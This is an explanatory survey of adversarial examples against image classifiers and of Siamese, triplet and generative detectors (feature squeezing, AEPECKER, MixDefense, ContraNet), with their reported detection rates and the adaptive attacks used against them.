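# Siamese networks for detecting perturbed inputs before classification

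## Background: adversarial examples, Siamese networks and detectors

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as the name of an animal to a photograph. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and a small, deliberate change to the input, often too slight for a person to notice, can make them give a wrong label. One proposed defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, a separate component that flags inputs that appear to have been tampered with. Several such detectors use a Siamese network, a neural network trained to determine whether two things match. The detector compares the input with some reference and flags it when the two do not match closely enough.

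### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, gave the phenomenon its name. They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. Write f for the classifier, x for an image whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and l for the chosen label. The search is for the change r that

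minimises ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l, with every value of x + r still between 0 and 1.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (Szegedy et al., 2013) reports barely visible changes that caused misclassification for every image tried, on every network studied. Random noise does far less harm. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, enough to make the digits hardly readable, left it at 51%.

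Later work usually fixes the permitted size of the change in advance. In the definition that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give, x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if

D(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier mislabels x′.

Here D measures distance and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Many papers also require the classifier to have labelled x correctly before the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, while a targeted attack must cause a particular one.

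For images, D is nearly always one of three norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, define as follows:

- L0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|.

A small example shows how differently these distance measures behave. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (Zuo, Yang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates an attack that changes one pixel from (0.32, 0.56, 0.62) to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96). The L2 distance is √(0.01² + 0.01² + 0.34²), or about 0.34. Suppose another attacker shifts every value in the image by only 8/255, a common limit in research on CIFAR-10.

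| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, mostly in its blue value | 1 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Every value, by 8/255 | 1,024 | 1.74 | 0.03 |

The one-pixel change is as small as possible under L0 and very large under L∞, while the uniform shift is the reverse. A budget is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm. A detector that does well under one norm may also do badly under another, since it can look for the bright dot left by a single altered pixel but will find no such dot after a uniform shift. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that none of the three norms matches human perception exactly. Real attackers also need not respect any of them. Carlini and colleagues defend the convention on practical grounds, arguing that a system that fails against an attacker with such a tight limit will almost certainly fail against a freer one.

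An attacker who has the network's weights can compute an adversarial change from the gradient of the classifier's loss (the measure of error that training reduces). For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change increases the loss. The fast gradient sign method, introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any value that has moved more than ε from the original back within that limit. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the weakness to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks, which lets thousands of tiny changes, all in harmful directions, add up to a large change in the output.

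### Types of attacker

How easily an attack succeeds depends on what the attacker knows. In the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025), a white-box attacker knows everything about the system and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as a network's architecture but not its weights.

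An attacker with only black-box access can still craft adversarial examples. If the system returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change between queries. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between two labels, one query at a time. NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

A transfer attack can work without querying the target. The attacker builds an adversarial example against a substitute network and sends it to the target, relying on both networks to make the same mistake. Szegedy and colleagues gave the first evidence that this works. Examples they made for one digit-reading network caused a smaller network to misread 20.3% of the digits, whereas random noise of greater average size caused it to misread none.

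An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines it as an attack constructed after the defence is completely specified, by an adversary who exploits knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model, meaning the stated assumptions about the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. When the defence is a detector, the attacker looks for an input that fools the classifier and also passes the detector. An attacker with white-box access can do this with a small change to the method, by adding the detector's score to the loss that the gradient steps minimise.

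In a system with a detector, "white-box" can refer to the attacker's access to the classifier, the detector or both. Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, test a detector for CLIP, a widely used model that relates images to text. Their attacker has white-box access to CLIP, but the attacks target only CLIP's label and ignore the detector. They are therefore white-box attacks on the classifier but not adaptive attacks on the defence, and such results do not show what would happen if the attacker targeted both.

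### Siamese networks

The Siamese network came out of a project at AT&T Bell Laboratories to detect forged signatures. In *Signature Verification using a "Siamese" Time Delay Neural Network*, Bromley, Guyon and colleagues (1994) wanted to check signatures from a pen tablet against a record of at most 80 bytes, small enough for the magnetic strip of a credit card. An ordinary classifier suits this task poorly because it would need a class for every customer and retraining whenever a new customer arrived. The team instead trained a network to compare signatures.

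The network had two identical halves. Each half took one signature, recorded as eight measurements such as pen position and speed at 200 points, and turned it into a shorter list of numbers, now called an embedding. A final unit computed the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The network was trained on up to 7,701 pairs. Half were two genuine signatures by the same person, 40% paired a genuine signature with a forgery of it, and 10% paired a genuine signature with another person's signature. Training pushed the cosine towards 1 for the genuine pairs and towards −0.9 or −1 for the rest.

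The two halves had to keep the same weights throughout training. A signature therefore yields the same embedding whichever half it enters, so any distance between two embeddings comes from the signatures rather than from differences between the networks. Because the halves are identical, only one is needed after training. The system stored a summary of the embeddings of a person's last six signatures, computed the embedding of each new signature, and accepted the signature if its embedding was within a threshold distance of the summary. With the threshold set to catch 80% of forgeries, the best network accepted 95.5% of genuine signatures.

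Chopra, Hadsell and LeCun applied the idea to faces in *Learning a Similarity Metric Discriminatively, with Application to Face Verification*. In this task, the number of people is large and unknown at training time, and there may be only a few pictures of each person. The design is still in use. Pal and Singh (2026), in *Integrated Feature Selection for classification and Representation Learning with Group-Lasso Siamese Networks*, say its main advantage is that a trained network can compare pairs it has never seen without retraining.

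Detecting perturbed inputs is harder than detecting forged signatures for two reasons. First, a perturbed image can be closer to its original, pixel by pixel, than two unaltered photographs of the same object are to each other, so the network has to react to a tiny harmful difference while ignoring much larger harmless ones. Second, an attacker who perturbs images may be able to compute a gradient through the network that checks them, whereas the forgers at Bell Laboratories could only copy signatures by hand from an example on a screen.

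### Contrastive and triplet loss

Bromley and colleagues trained towards fixed target values of the cosine. The form that became standard for pairs comes from Hadsell, Chopra and LeCun (2006), in *Dimensionality Reduction by Learning an Invariant Mapping*. Let D now stand for the Euclidean distance between the two embeddings of a pair, and let Y be 0 if the pair matches and 1 if it does not. The contrastive loss for the pair is

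(1 − Y) · ½D² + Y · ½ · max(0, m − D)²,

where m is a positive number, the margin. For a matching pair only the left-hand term counts, and it grows with distance. For a non-matching pair only the right-hand term counts, and it is positive only while the two embeddings are nearer than m. With m = 1:

- a matching pair at distance 0.2 costs ½ × 0.2² = 0.02;
- a non-matching pair at distance 0.6 costs ½ × (1 − 0.6)² = 0.08;
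- a non-matching pair at distance 1.3 costs nothing, and training leaves it where it is.

Hadsell and colleagues compare the effect to springs. Matching points attract each other at any distance, and non-matching points repel each other until they are m apart. Without the repulsion, the network could reduce the loss to zero by giving every input the same embedding.

Published versions of the formula differ. Caffe, a deep learning library from Berkeley, at first used m − D² in place of (m − D)², according to BAIR's *ContrastiveLoss* page. Pal and Singh also print their loss with m − D². With that version, the non-matching pair at distance 0.6 would have a loss of 0.32 instead of 0.08. The margin would also apply to the squared distance, so margins from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula.

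The triplet loss works with three inputs at a time: an anchor a, a matching example p and a non-matching example n. In the version of Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, a face recognition system from Google, the loss for one triplet is

max(0, ‖g(a) − g(p)‖² − ‖g(a) − g(n)‖² + α),

where g(·) is the embedding and α the margin, which they set to 0.2. If the squared distance from the anchor is 0.3 to the match and 0.4 to the non-match, the loss is 0.1. Once the non-match has moved out to 0.5 or beyond, the loss is zero.

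The contrastive loss concerns absolute distances, and the triplet loss concerns only which of two distances is larger, and by how much. Schroff and colleagues count this in favour of triplets, because pictures of one person may then spread out in the embedding space instead of crowding onto a single point. For a detector there is a price. A detector normally applies one threshold to every input, and a correct ordering around each anchor does not guarantee that a single cut-off will suit all anchors. (It served well enough for faces, where FaceNet verified pairs with one distance threshold.)

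Schroff and colleagues also found that the choice of triplets matters a great deal. Most possible triplets already satisfy the margin and teach the network nothing, so the team searched each training batch for difficult non-matching faces. The choice of examples presumably matters for perturbed inputs too, because a similarity network trained only on weak attacks would learn little about strong ones.

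### Where the detector sits

In the basic arrangement, the similarity network receives an input x before the classifier does. The network computes the embedding g(x) and its distance from the embedding of a reference. If the distance is at most a threshold τ, the classifier labels the input as usual. If the distance exceeds τ, the detector flags the input. The designer has to decide how the system handles flagged inputs.

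The simplest response to a flagged input is to reject it. Another is to send it to a person. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain inputs to security analysts; researchers identified only 100 of 4,600 such inputs as adversarial examples. A third option is to replace the flagged input with a cleaned copy and classify that, as Zuo and colleagues' detector AEPECKER does.

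Designs differ most in the choice of reference:

- The reference can be a processed copy of the input itself, on the reasoning that smoothing or repairing an image changes a perturbed one more than a clean one.
- It can be a set of known clean examples, as in *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025), which flags an image if even its highest similarity to any class falls below a threshold.
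- It can be the earlier queries to the same system, an approach with the name stateful detection, which looks for the runs of near-identical inputs that black-box attacks tend to produce.

The main alternative to a detector is adversarial training, which changes the classifier itself. During training, the developer repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current network and adds them to the data with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the method, and NIST lists it among the few defences that have remained effective against strong attacks. It takes a lot of computation, because the attacks have to run repeatedly during training, and it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs.

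A detector avoids retraining the classifier, which helps people who cannot retrain it or will not accept the resulting loss of accuracy. However, the detector may reject some clean inputs. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) kept a CIFAR-10 classifier fixed and trained a copy of it on adversarial examples to serve as a verifier. The verifier flags an input when its own output gives little support to the classifier's label. The classifier's accuracy on clean images stayed at about 93%, while the verifier's was 85.7% after training. The combined system rejected 5.6% of clean images.

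### Measuring a detector

At a given threshold, a detector has a detection rate, the share of perturbed inputs it flags, and a false positive rate, the share of clean inputs it flags. When calculating the detection rate, researchers often count only attacks that change the classifier's label, since failed attacks don't need to be detected. In these terms, the signature network of Bromley and colleagues had a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 4.5%, having rejected 24 of 532 genuine signatures.

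A threshold that catches more perturbed inputs usually flags more clean ones too, and flagging every input would make both the detection rate and the false positive rate 100%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed input gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 50% for a detector that guesses and 100% for a perfect one.

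The area under the ROC curve can make a detector look better than it is, because most of the area comes from false positive rates too high for practical use. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked their own verifier adaptively and reported both the area and the detection rates at fixed false positive rates. Against PGD with an L∞ budget, the area on CIFAR-10 was 79%, but the verifier detected only 39% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, and 22% at a rate of 1%. Against an attack with an L2 budget, the area was 65%, which is still better than guessing, but at the 5% rate the verifier detected only 2.7% of attacks, so it flagged perturbed images less often than clean ones.

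Wan and Yang report far better figures for their CLIP detector, which caught 99.97% of successful PGD attacks and raised 27 false alarms on 100,000 normal images. At that rate, a service that receives a million clean images a day would wrongly flag about 270 of them, compared with 50,000 at a false positive rate of 5%. The two studies used different classifiers, images and budgets, any of which could help explain the gap. So could the attacks, which ignored the detector in Wan and Yang's tests but targeted it in Vashagh and Razavi-Far's.

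### The dispute

Proponents of similarity detectors argue that a perturbation leaves traces that show up when the input is compared with the right reference, so a detector can protect an existing classifier without changing it. Critics reply that the detector is itself a neural network that can be fooled, and that an attacker who knows about it can craft an input that gets past both the detector and the classifier. Others give up on stopping a fully informed attacker and value detectors for the narrower purpose of making attacks slower and harder for someone who can only send queries and cannot see how the system checks them.

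## The case for comparing an input with a processed copy of itself

A detector that compares an input with a processed copy of itself needs no library of clean examples and no record of earlier queries. The method rests on the assumption that processing disturbs a perturbed input more than a clean one. This is plausible for images because an adversarial change depends on particular pixel values, while the visible content of a photograph survives some blurring or a reduction to fewer colours. The earliest detector of this kind compared the two versions with a fixed formula. AEPECKER replaced the formula with a Siamese network, and MixDefense and ContraNet later replaced the processed copy with an image generated from the classifier's prediction.

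### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, argued that image classifiers accept far more distinct inputs than they need, which gives attackers room to search. Their detector makes a simplified, or "squeezed", copy of the image and runs the same classifier on both versions. Write g(x) for the list of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the possible labels. The detector's score is

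‖g(x) − g(x_squeezed)‖₁,

the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists. The score is 0 when the lists agree and 2 when the classifier is certain of a different label each time. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1 for the original, but 0.2 and 0.8 for the copy, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector flags any image whose score exceeds a threshold.

Squeezing takes two main forms. Reducing the colour depth rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels. At a depth of one bit, each value becomes 0 or 1, so raising a value from 0.1 to 0.4 does not change the copy. A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, which removes isolated outliers. Colour reduction works best against many small changes, and the median filter works best against a few large ones. Because an operator cannot know which attack to expect, the detector computes a score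 for each squeezer and uses the highest.

No part of this detector learns from adversarial examples. Xu and colleagues chose the threshold so that at most 5% of the clean images in their training set exceeded it. They tested the detector on eleven attacks that were not designed to evade it. It caught 98.2% of the successful adversarial examples on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The false positive rates were 4.0%, 4.9% and 8.3%, respectively. Detection varied considerably by attack. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's attacks, which search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, but only 21% of those from the much cruder fast gradient sign method. The team thinks this is probably because cruder attacks make larger changes, and these squeezers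 are suited to small ones.

The detector did not hold up once an attack took account of it. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, started from a search that minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · J(x′),

where J is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and c sets its weight against the size of the change. At each step they ran the classifier on both the image and its smoothed copy, and followed the gradients from both. Rounding colours leaves no usable gradient, so they omitted that branch from the gradient and simply checked candidate images against the complete detector, restarting from random points to find more candidates.

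The attack succeeded on every image tried, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10 the average L2 change was 0.60, compared with 0.21 for a classifier with no defence. The detector gave the adversarial images a lower average suspicion score (0.168) than the originals (0.225), so lowering the threshold would not have helped.

Xu and colleagues replied with tests on MNIST. He and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.3076 from an earlier version of the detector. Against a different digit classifier and a threshold of 0.0029, the same attack succeeded 68% of the time. Targeted versions, which had to produce a particular label, succeeded 44% or 24% of the time. Xu and colleagues also objected that the attack changed some pixels by nearly the maximum possible amount. Clipping every change to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, cut the success rate to 1% for untargeted attacks and to zero for targeted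 ones. An attack that searched within that limit from the start might do better. The reply included no adaptive test on CIFAR-10, where the successful changes had been much smaller.

When the defenders drew the cut-off for rounding at random, the untargeted attack's success rate fell from 68% to 17%, but an attacker who optimised against three cut-offs at once raised it back to about 47%. Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, got past the detector more simply on both MNIST and CIFAR-10 by running the standard attacks at stronger settings. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), a follow-up paper by the defence's own designers, had warned that the success of such simple defences does not rule out effective attacks.

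### AEPECKER: learning the comparison

Feature squeezing applies a fixed formula to the classifier's outputs for an image and its squeezed copy, reducing their difference to one number. It can detect a perturbed image only if squeezing changes those outputs. Zuo and colleagues designed AEPECKER to avoid this limitation by giving both images to a Siamese network that learns from examples which differences matter. They restricted it to L0 attacks, which alter few pixels.

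Their tests include two such attacks. The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA) starts from the clean image and repeatedly alters the pixels with the most influence on the label the attacker wants. CW-L0, Carlini and Wagner's few-pixel attack, instead begins by allowing changes to every pixel, then freezes the pixels that matter least until it can no longer find a successful change.

Both attacks limit the number of altered pixels but not the size of each alteration. An attacker who can change only a few pixels has the most effect by making each one very dark or very bright. Zuo and colleagues tracked the search on 100 CIFAR-10 images and found that as the number of altered pixels fell, the share with extreme values rose, reaching about 90% at the end. The altered pixels also tend to be scattered across the image, because the attack does not select for adjacent pixels.

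AEPECKER's processing exploits both habits. It uses inpainting, a technique from photo restoration that fills in damaged spots from their surroundings. The program has to find the spots first, and does so separately for the red, green and blue channels:

1. It marks a value as suspect if it is below a lower limit α. It also marks a value above an upper limit β, provided at least one of the pixel's other two channels is no higher than 0.7. The proviso spares pixels that are bright in all three channels, which usually belong to something like sky.
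2. It removes the mark from any connected group larger than a set size, since altered pixels rarely form large patches.
3. It replaces the values that remain marked with estimates from the pixels around them.

With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the program marks for repair the blue value of the pixel from the one-pixel example above. An attack changed that pixel to (0.33, 0.55, 0.96), so its blue value exceeds 0.8 and its red value is below 0.7. The program leaves alone a white cloud pixel with values (0.95, 0.96, 0.97).

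Inpainting alone is a fair defence. On CIFAR-10, it restored the correct label to 87.3% of the CW-L0 images and 96.1% of the JSMA images with the best settings for each attack. It lowered accuracy on clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly from 100% to 95.6%. With a single compromise setting (α = 0.1, β = 0.7), it repaired 87.3% of the CW-L0 images and 88.8% of the JSMA images.

The Siamese network takes the original image in one half and the inpainted copy in the other. The halves share their weights. Each is small, with two convolutional layers that scan the image with 3 × 3 filters, then two ordinary layers. Each half outputs an embedding of ten numbers that add up to one.

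Training uses the contrastive loss of Hadsell and colleagues. A clean image and its inpainted copy count as a matching pair (Y = 0), and a perturbed image and its inpainted copy count as a non-matching pair (Y = 1). For each attack, Zuo and colleagues trained on 10,000 clean and 10,000 perturbed images and tested on another 1,000 of each. Every perturbed image had fooled its target classifier. Training took less than half an hour on one graphics card.

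The CIFAR-10 results compare well with those of feature squeezing, which Zuo and colleagues took from the original paper:

| Detector | False positive rate | CW-L0 detected | JSMA detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEPECKER trained on CW-L0 | 5.5% | 97.1% | 98.7% |
| AEPECKER trained on JSMA | 0.0% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| AEPECKER trained on both | 2.0% | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| AEPECKER with colour reduction instead of inpainting | 2.1% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
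| Feature squeezing, best results | 4.9% | 98.1% | 83.7% |
| Feature squeezing with colour reduction only | 5% | 36.5% | 4.1% |

(In the first two rows, the false positive rate comes from the test set for the attack used in training.)

The detector also recognised the attack left out of its training. The version trained on JSMA even caught more CW-L0 images than the version trained on CW-L0. The two attacks had targeted different classifiers, so AEPECKER does not seem to depend on which network it protects. These results are good evidence of generalisation within the L0 family, but little evidence of generalisation to other families, because JSMA and CW-L0 both produce scattered pixels with extreme values. A false positive rate of 2% would also matter more in a service where attacks are rare than in a test set where half the images are perturbed.

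### What the network may have learned

The colour reduction row in the table is the most informative result in the paper, and it can be read in two ways. Zuo and colleagues deliberately replaced inpainting with colour reduction, which does little against large changes to a few pixels. It restored the correct label to at most 27% of the JSMA images and 51% to 57% of the CW-L0 images, but the Siamese detector caught more than 99% of both. They concluded that AEPECKER does not need good processing, because the Siamese design detects discrepancies that a single score misses.

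Another explanation, inferred here and not reported in the paper, is that the network learned to recognise the marks of the attacks in its training set. Besides comparing differently, the two methods use different data: feature squeezing sets its threshold from clean images alone, whereas AEPECKER trains on thousands of images made by the attacks it will face. A convolutional network can easily learn to recognise an isolated pixel of extreme brightness, and colour reduction does not remove such a pixel. With three bits per channel, a blue value of 0.96 rounds to 1, so the bright dot is present in both the original and the copy. The network therefore cannot have relied on the dot disappearing, but it may have learned to give the two versions different embeddings whenever it found such dots.

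Under this explanation, the copy would still need some processing, since a network with shared weights always gives identical images identical embeddings, but almost any processing might do. Training an ordinary network with similar layers on the same clean and perturbed images, without the processed copies, would help test this explanation. If that network also detected about 99% of attacks, the comparison would be contributing little. The tests on the attack left out of training cannot settle the question, because the two attacks leave the same kind of mark.

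If the network has learned a general way to compare an image with its processed copy, a designer might adapt it to other attacks by changing the processing. If it has instead learned what L0 attacks look like, it will need examples of each new family of attacks, and an attacker can evade it by avoiding the signs it has learned.

### AEPECKER's adaptive test

Zuo and colleagues tested attackers who know how AEPECKER works. In one experiment, the attacker tried to keep the share of extreme values among the altered pixels below 80% while altering as few pixels as possible. This worked in only 5% of cases. In the main experiment, on 100 CIFAR-10 images, they used the search procedure that had defeated feature squeezing. At each step they inpainted the current image and checked whether the result still fooled the classifier. If it did not, they restarted the search, up to ten times. The attack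 evaded detection in only 7% of cases, compared with 100% in the attack on feature squeezing.

The difference is less impressive than it looks because the search, as the paper describes it, does not use the Siamese network. It looks for images that still fool the classifier after inpainting. The colour-reduction experiment had shown that the detector catches perturbed images whether or not the processing repairs them, so fooling the classifier after inpainting is a poor predictor of evading the detector. The attacker was also limited to changing under 2% of the pixels, or about 20 out of 1,024.

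Zuo and colleagues acknowledge most of these gaps. They did not try an attack that adds the detector to the loss, which is how Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated ten other detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They left to future work ImageNet, a wider range of classifiers, and L∞ attacks, which need not leave bright dots. The 7% is best treated as a minimum for what an informed attacker could achieve.

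### MixDefense: a reference drawn from the label

A processed copy is an awkward reference, because the processing has to suit the attack and may leave part of the perturbation in place. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *MixDefense*, instead use the mismatch between what an adversarial image shows and the label the classifier gives it. Suppose that a perturbed photograph of a stop sign receives the label "speed limit 30". A generator that takes both the photograph and the label will draw something like a speed-limit sign, and the difference from the photograph reveals the attack. Given a clean photograph and the correct label, it redraws the stop sign. The classifier has to run before the check, but the system can withhold the label until the check is complete.

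The first of MixDefense's two layers looks for large perturbations before the classifier runs. For each pixel, it measures how far the three colour values depart from their average, using a method that suppresses ordinary image content and brings out isolated noise. Filters from steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, then sharpen the noise further. The resulting values cluster near zero in a clean image and spread out in a heavily perturbed one. A single score measures this spread, and the designers set its threshold with random noise instead of real attacks. On mixtures of clean and heavily perturbed images, this layer was right at least 97% of the time.

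Gao and colleagues also look for noise, but they use a network to evaluate it. Their two-stream detector is pseudo-Siamese, meaning that its two branches do not share weights. One branch takes the image and the other takes a map of its noise. Separate weights make sense for such different inputs, but they can also make the branches' outputs differ. In a true Siamese network, the outputs differ only if the inputs do.

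The second layer of MixDefense is the first version of ContraNet. An encoder summarises the image's colours and textures as a list of numbers, and a generator turns that list and the predicted label into a new image. A triplet network then compares the new image with the input. In training, the anchor is a clean image, the matching example is its reconstruction with the correct label, and the non-matching example is its reconstruction with a wrong label. Because the training data contain no adversarial examples, this version cannot have learned the traces of particular attacks, which removes the main doubt about AEPECKER. Its accuracy against small perturbations was at least 85%. The complete system labelled 90.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, down from 94.3% for the classifier alone.

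Yang and colleagues argued that an adaptive attack on MixDefense would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. The label reaches the generator through a step that picks the highest-scoring class, and no gradient passes through it. In a case study on traffic signs, they used the fast gradient sign method to look for perturbed images that the generator would reproduce faithfully. In the paper's pictures, the generator still produced the sign named by the label, even when the attacker could alter the encoder's output directly.

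This evidence is limited, because the case study presents example images without a rate of evasion, and a one-step attack is a weak test. The argument about gradients also has a gap, because an attacker who wants a particular label knows in advance that the generator will receive that label, and can hold it fixed while computing gradients through the rest of the system.

### ContraNet under attack

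The same group went on to test the idea much harder. Yang, Gao and colleagues, in *What You See is Not What the Network Infers*, a paper for a 2022 security symposium, present an enlarged ContraNet with three checks, any of which can reject an input:

- A learned comparison uses one network to embed the input and another to embed the generated image, and a third network decides whether the two match.
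- A fixed formula, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the two images pixel by pixel.
- A discriminator looks only at the generated image and rejects it if it seems unrealistic, as tends to happen when the label contradicts the input.

The embedding networks train on triplets but do not share weights, so this version is closer to a pseudo-Siamese network than a Siamese one. The designers also added PGD examples to the training data for the learned comparison, which makes this version less independent of known attacks than the earlier one.

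ContraNet detected 92.6% of successful PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. The attacks had an L∞ budget of 8/255 and were not designed to evade the detector. Feature squeezing detected 65.5% in the same test. At a false positive rate of 3%, ContraNet detected 83.6%.

For the adaptive tests, Yang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier, the generator and all three checks. Their strongest attack was Orthogonal-PGD, a version of PGD for breaking detectors. It adjusts each step so that progress against the classifier does not undo progress against the detector, or the reverse. They report the share of attacks that fail, either because the classifier gives the right label or because the detector flags the image:

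| Attack on CIFAR-10, L∞ budget 8/255, 5% false positives | Share of attacks that fail |
|---|---|
| PGD against the classifier only | 90.6% |
| Orthogonal-PGD against the classifier and all of ContraNet's losses | 63.7% |
| Orthogonal-PGD against the classifier and the learned comparison only | 38.1% |
| The same attack, with an adversarially trained classifier | 89.8% |

By this measure, about 62% of the strongest attacks got past ContraNet. Four other detectors in the same comparison stopped no attacks at this budget. The 62% is not directly comparable to AEPECKER's 7%, because only ContraNet's attacker could compute gradients through the whole detector.

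The results also show that the learned comparison, the part most like a Siamese network, was both the most useful check against small perturbations and the easiest to fool. Attacking it alone worked much better than attacking all parts at once, probably because a simpler goal is easier to optimise. If Yang and colleagues had tested only the seemingly more thorough attack on all parts, they would have reported a failure rate of 63.7% and overstated how well the defence works.

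They also argue in ContraNet's favour that, to pass all three checks, an image must resemble what the generator draws for the wrong label. An attacker who makes a picture of a car look like a horse has defeated the purpose of the attack, since the label "horse" is then arguably correct. Their examples support this at large budgets, where some of the evading images look like the target class. The argument is less convincing at 8/255, where most attacks succeeded even though changing each value by about 3% is rarely enough to make one object look like another.

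Combining ContraNet with an adversarially trained classifier raised the share of failed attacks to 89.8%. The two defences appear to work well together, but the combination requires the retraining that a detector is meant to avoid. The table also does not show how much each defence contributes. In another test, AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks on classifiers, failed against the same classifier 57% of the time with no detector. Adding ContraNet raised the figure to 85%, though AutoAttack did not target the detector.

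Generating a reference takes a lot of computation. ContraNet needs about 4.65 billion arithmetic operations per image, around 17 times as many as the CIFAR-10 classifier it protected in these tests. It added only about 12% to the computation of the largest adversarially trained classifier in the study. The method also depends on labels that correspond to clearly different pictures. Yang and colleagues reported that the first version worked well on traffic signs but tended to do worse on ImageNet, where some photographs fit several labels and others carry the wrong one. They merged similar ImageNet classes into ten broad ones before testing the later version.

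## The case for comparing an input with known clean examples

A detector can compare an input with clean images whose labels are known, rather than with a reference derived from the input itself. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". A second network may still embed the photograph near those of other cats, and the mismatch between these neighbours and the label "dog" then reveals the attack. This works only if the perturbation changes the label without also moving the embedding close to those of dogs.

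### Grouping by learned features

Before the system goes into service, the designer prepares the groups:

1. Compute the embedding g(x) of every image in a clean, labelled set.
2. Form one group per class. Either average the embeddings to get the centre of the class, or store them all so that the system can look up an input's nearest neighbours.
3. Use other clean images to choose a distance threshold τ, for example one that only 5% of them exceed.

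The detector then handles each new input as follows:

4. Compute its embedding and find the nearest group.
5. Flag the input if its distance from that group exceeds τ.
6. Also flag it if the class of the group differs from the classifier's label.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the cat centre is at (1, 0), the dog centre is at (0, 1) and τ = 0.5. An image with the embedding (0.9, 0.2) lies 0.22 from the cat centre, so it passes if the classifier labels it "cat" and fails step 6 if the classifier labels it "dog". An image at (−0.5, −0.5) lies 1.58 from both centres, so it fails step 5 whatever its label.

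A class centre is also called a prototype. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, lists among their advantages that they need little computation and that a person can trace their predictions to a distance. But a single centre describes a class badly if its images form several clusters, such as front and side views of cars. Comparing an input with its nearest clean examples can suit a class of any shape, but the system has to store and search those examples. Deep k-nearest neighbours, an early detector that uses this approach, runs the search at several layers of the classifier.

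The designer must also choose which network supplies the embeddings. The classifier's own layers are convenient, but an attack that changes the label must also change the outputs of some of those layers. If the embeddings come from a separate network, an attacker who does not know about the detector can evade it only if the perturbation made for the classifier also transfers to that network.

### Agreement with a second network

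Adam, Duvenaud and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples*, tested a version of step 6 on handwritten digits. They chose a triplet network as the second network because it is trained so differently from a classifier that the same perturbation should seldom fool both. The system draws 50 random training images of each digit, averages their similarity to the new image, and converts the ten averages into probabilities. It flags the image if the two networks' probabilities for the classifier's preferred label differ by 0.4 or more. For example, if the classifier labels an image a 3 with probability 0.95, the image passes when the triplet network gives that label a probability of 0.70 but is flagged when the probability is 0.30.

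A perturbation can get past this check only if it pushes both networks towards the same wrong label. Adam and colleagues perturbed images with the fast gradient sign method to fool the classifier. Of these images, 1,060 also fooled the triplet network, but the detector missed only 70.

The two networks gave the same label to 91.1% of clean digits, so flagging every disagreement would wrongly flag about 9% of them. The 0.4 threshold hardly helped, since the detector was correct on only 90% to 91% of the original images. Adam and colleagues did not consider false positives a major concern, but the rate is high given that the classifier alone labels 99% of the digits correctly.

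Some disagreement on clean images is unavoidable when the second network is less accurate than the classifier, because the two disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The share of clean images on which they disagree is at least the difference between their accuracies. If the classifier is 99% accurate and the second network is 91% accurate, they disagree on at least 8% of clean images.

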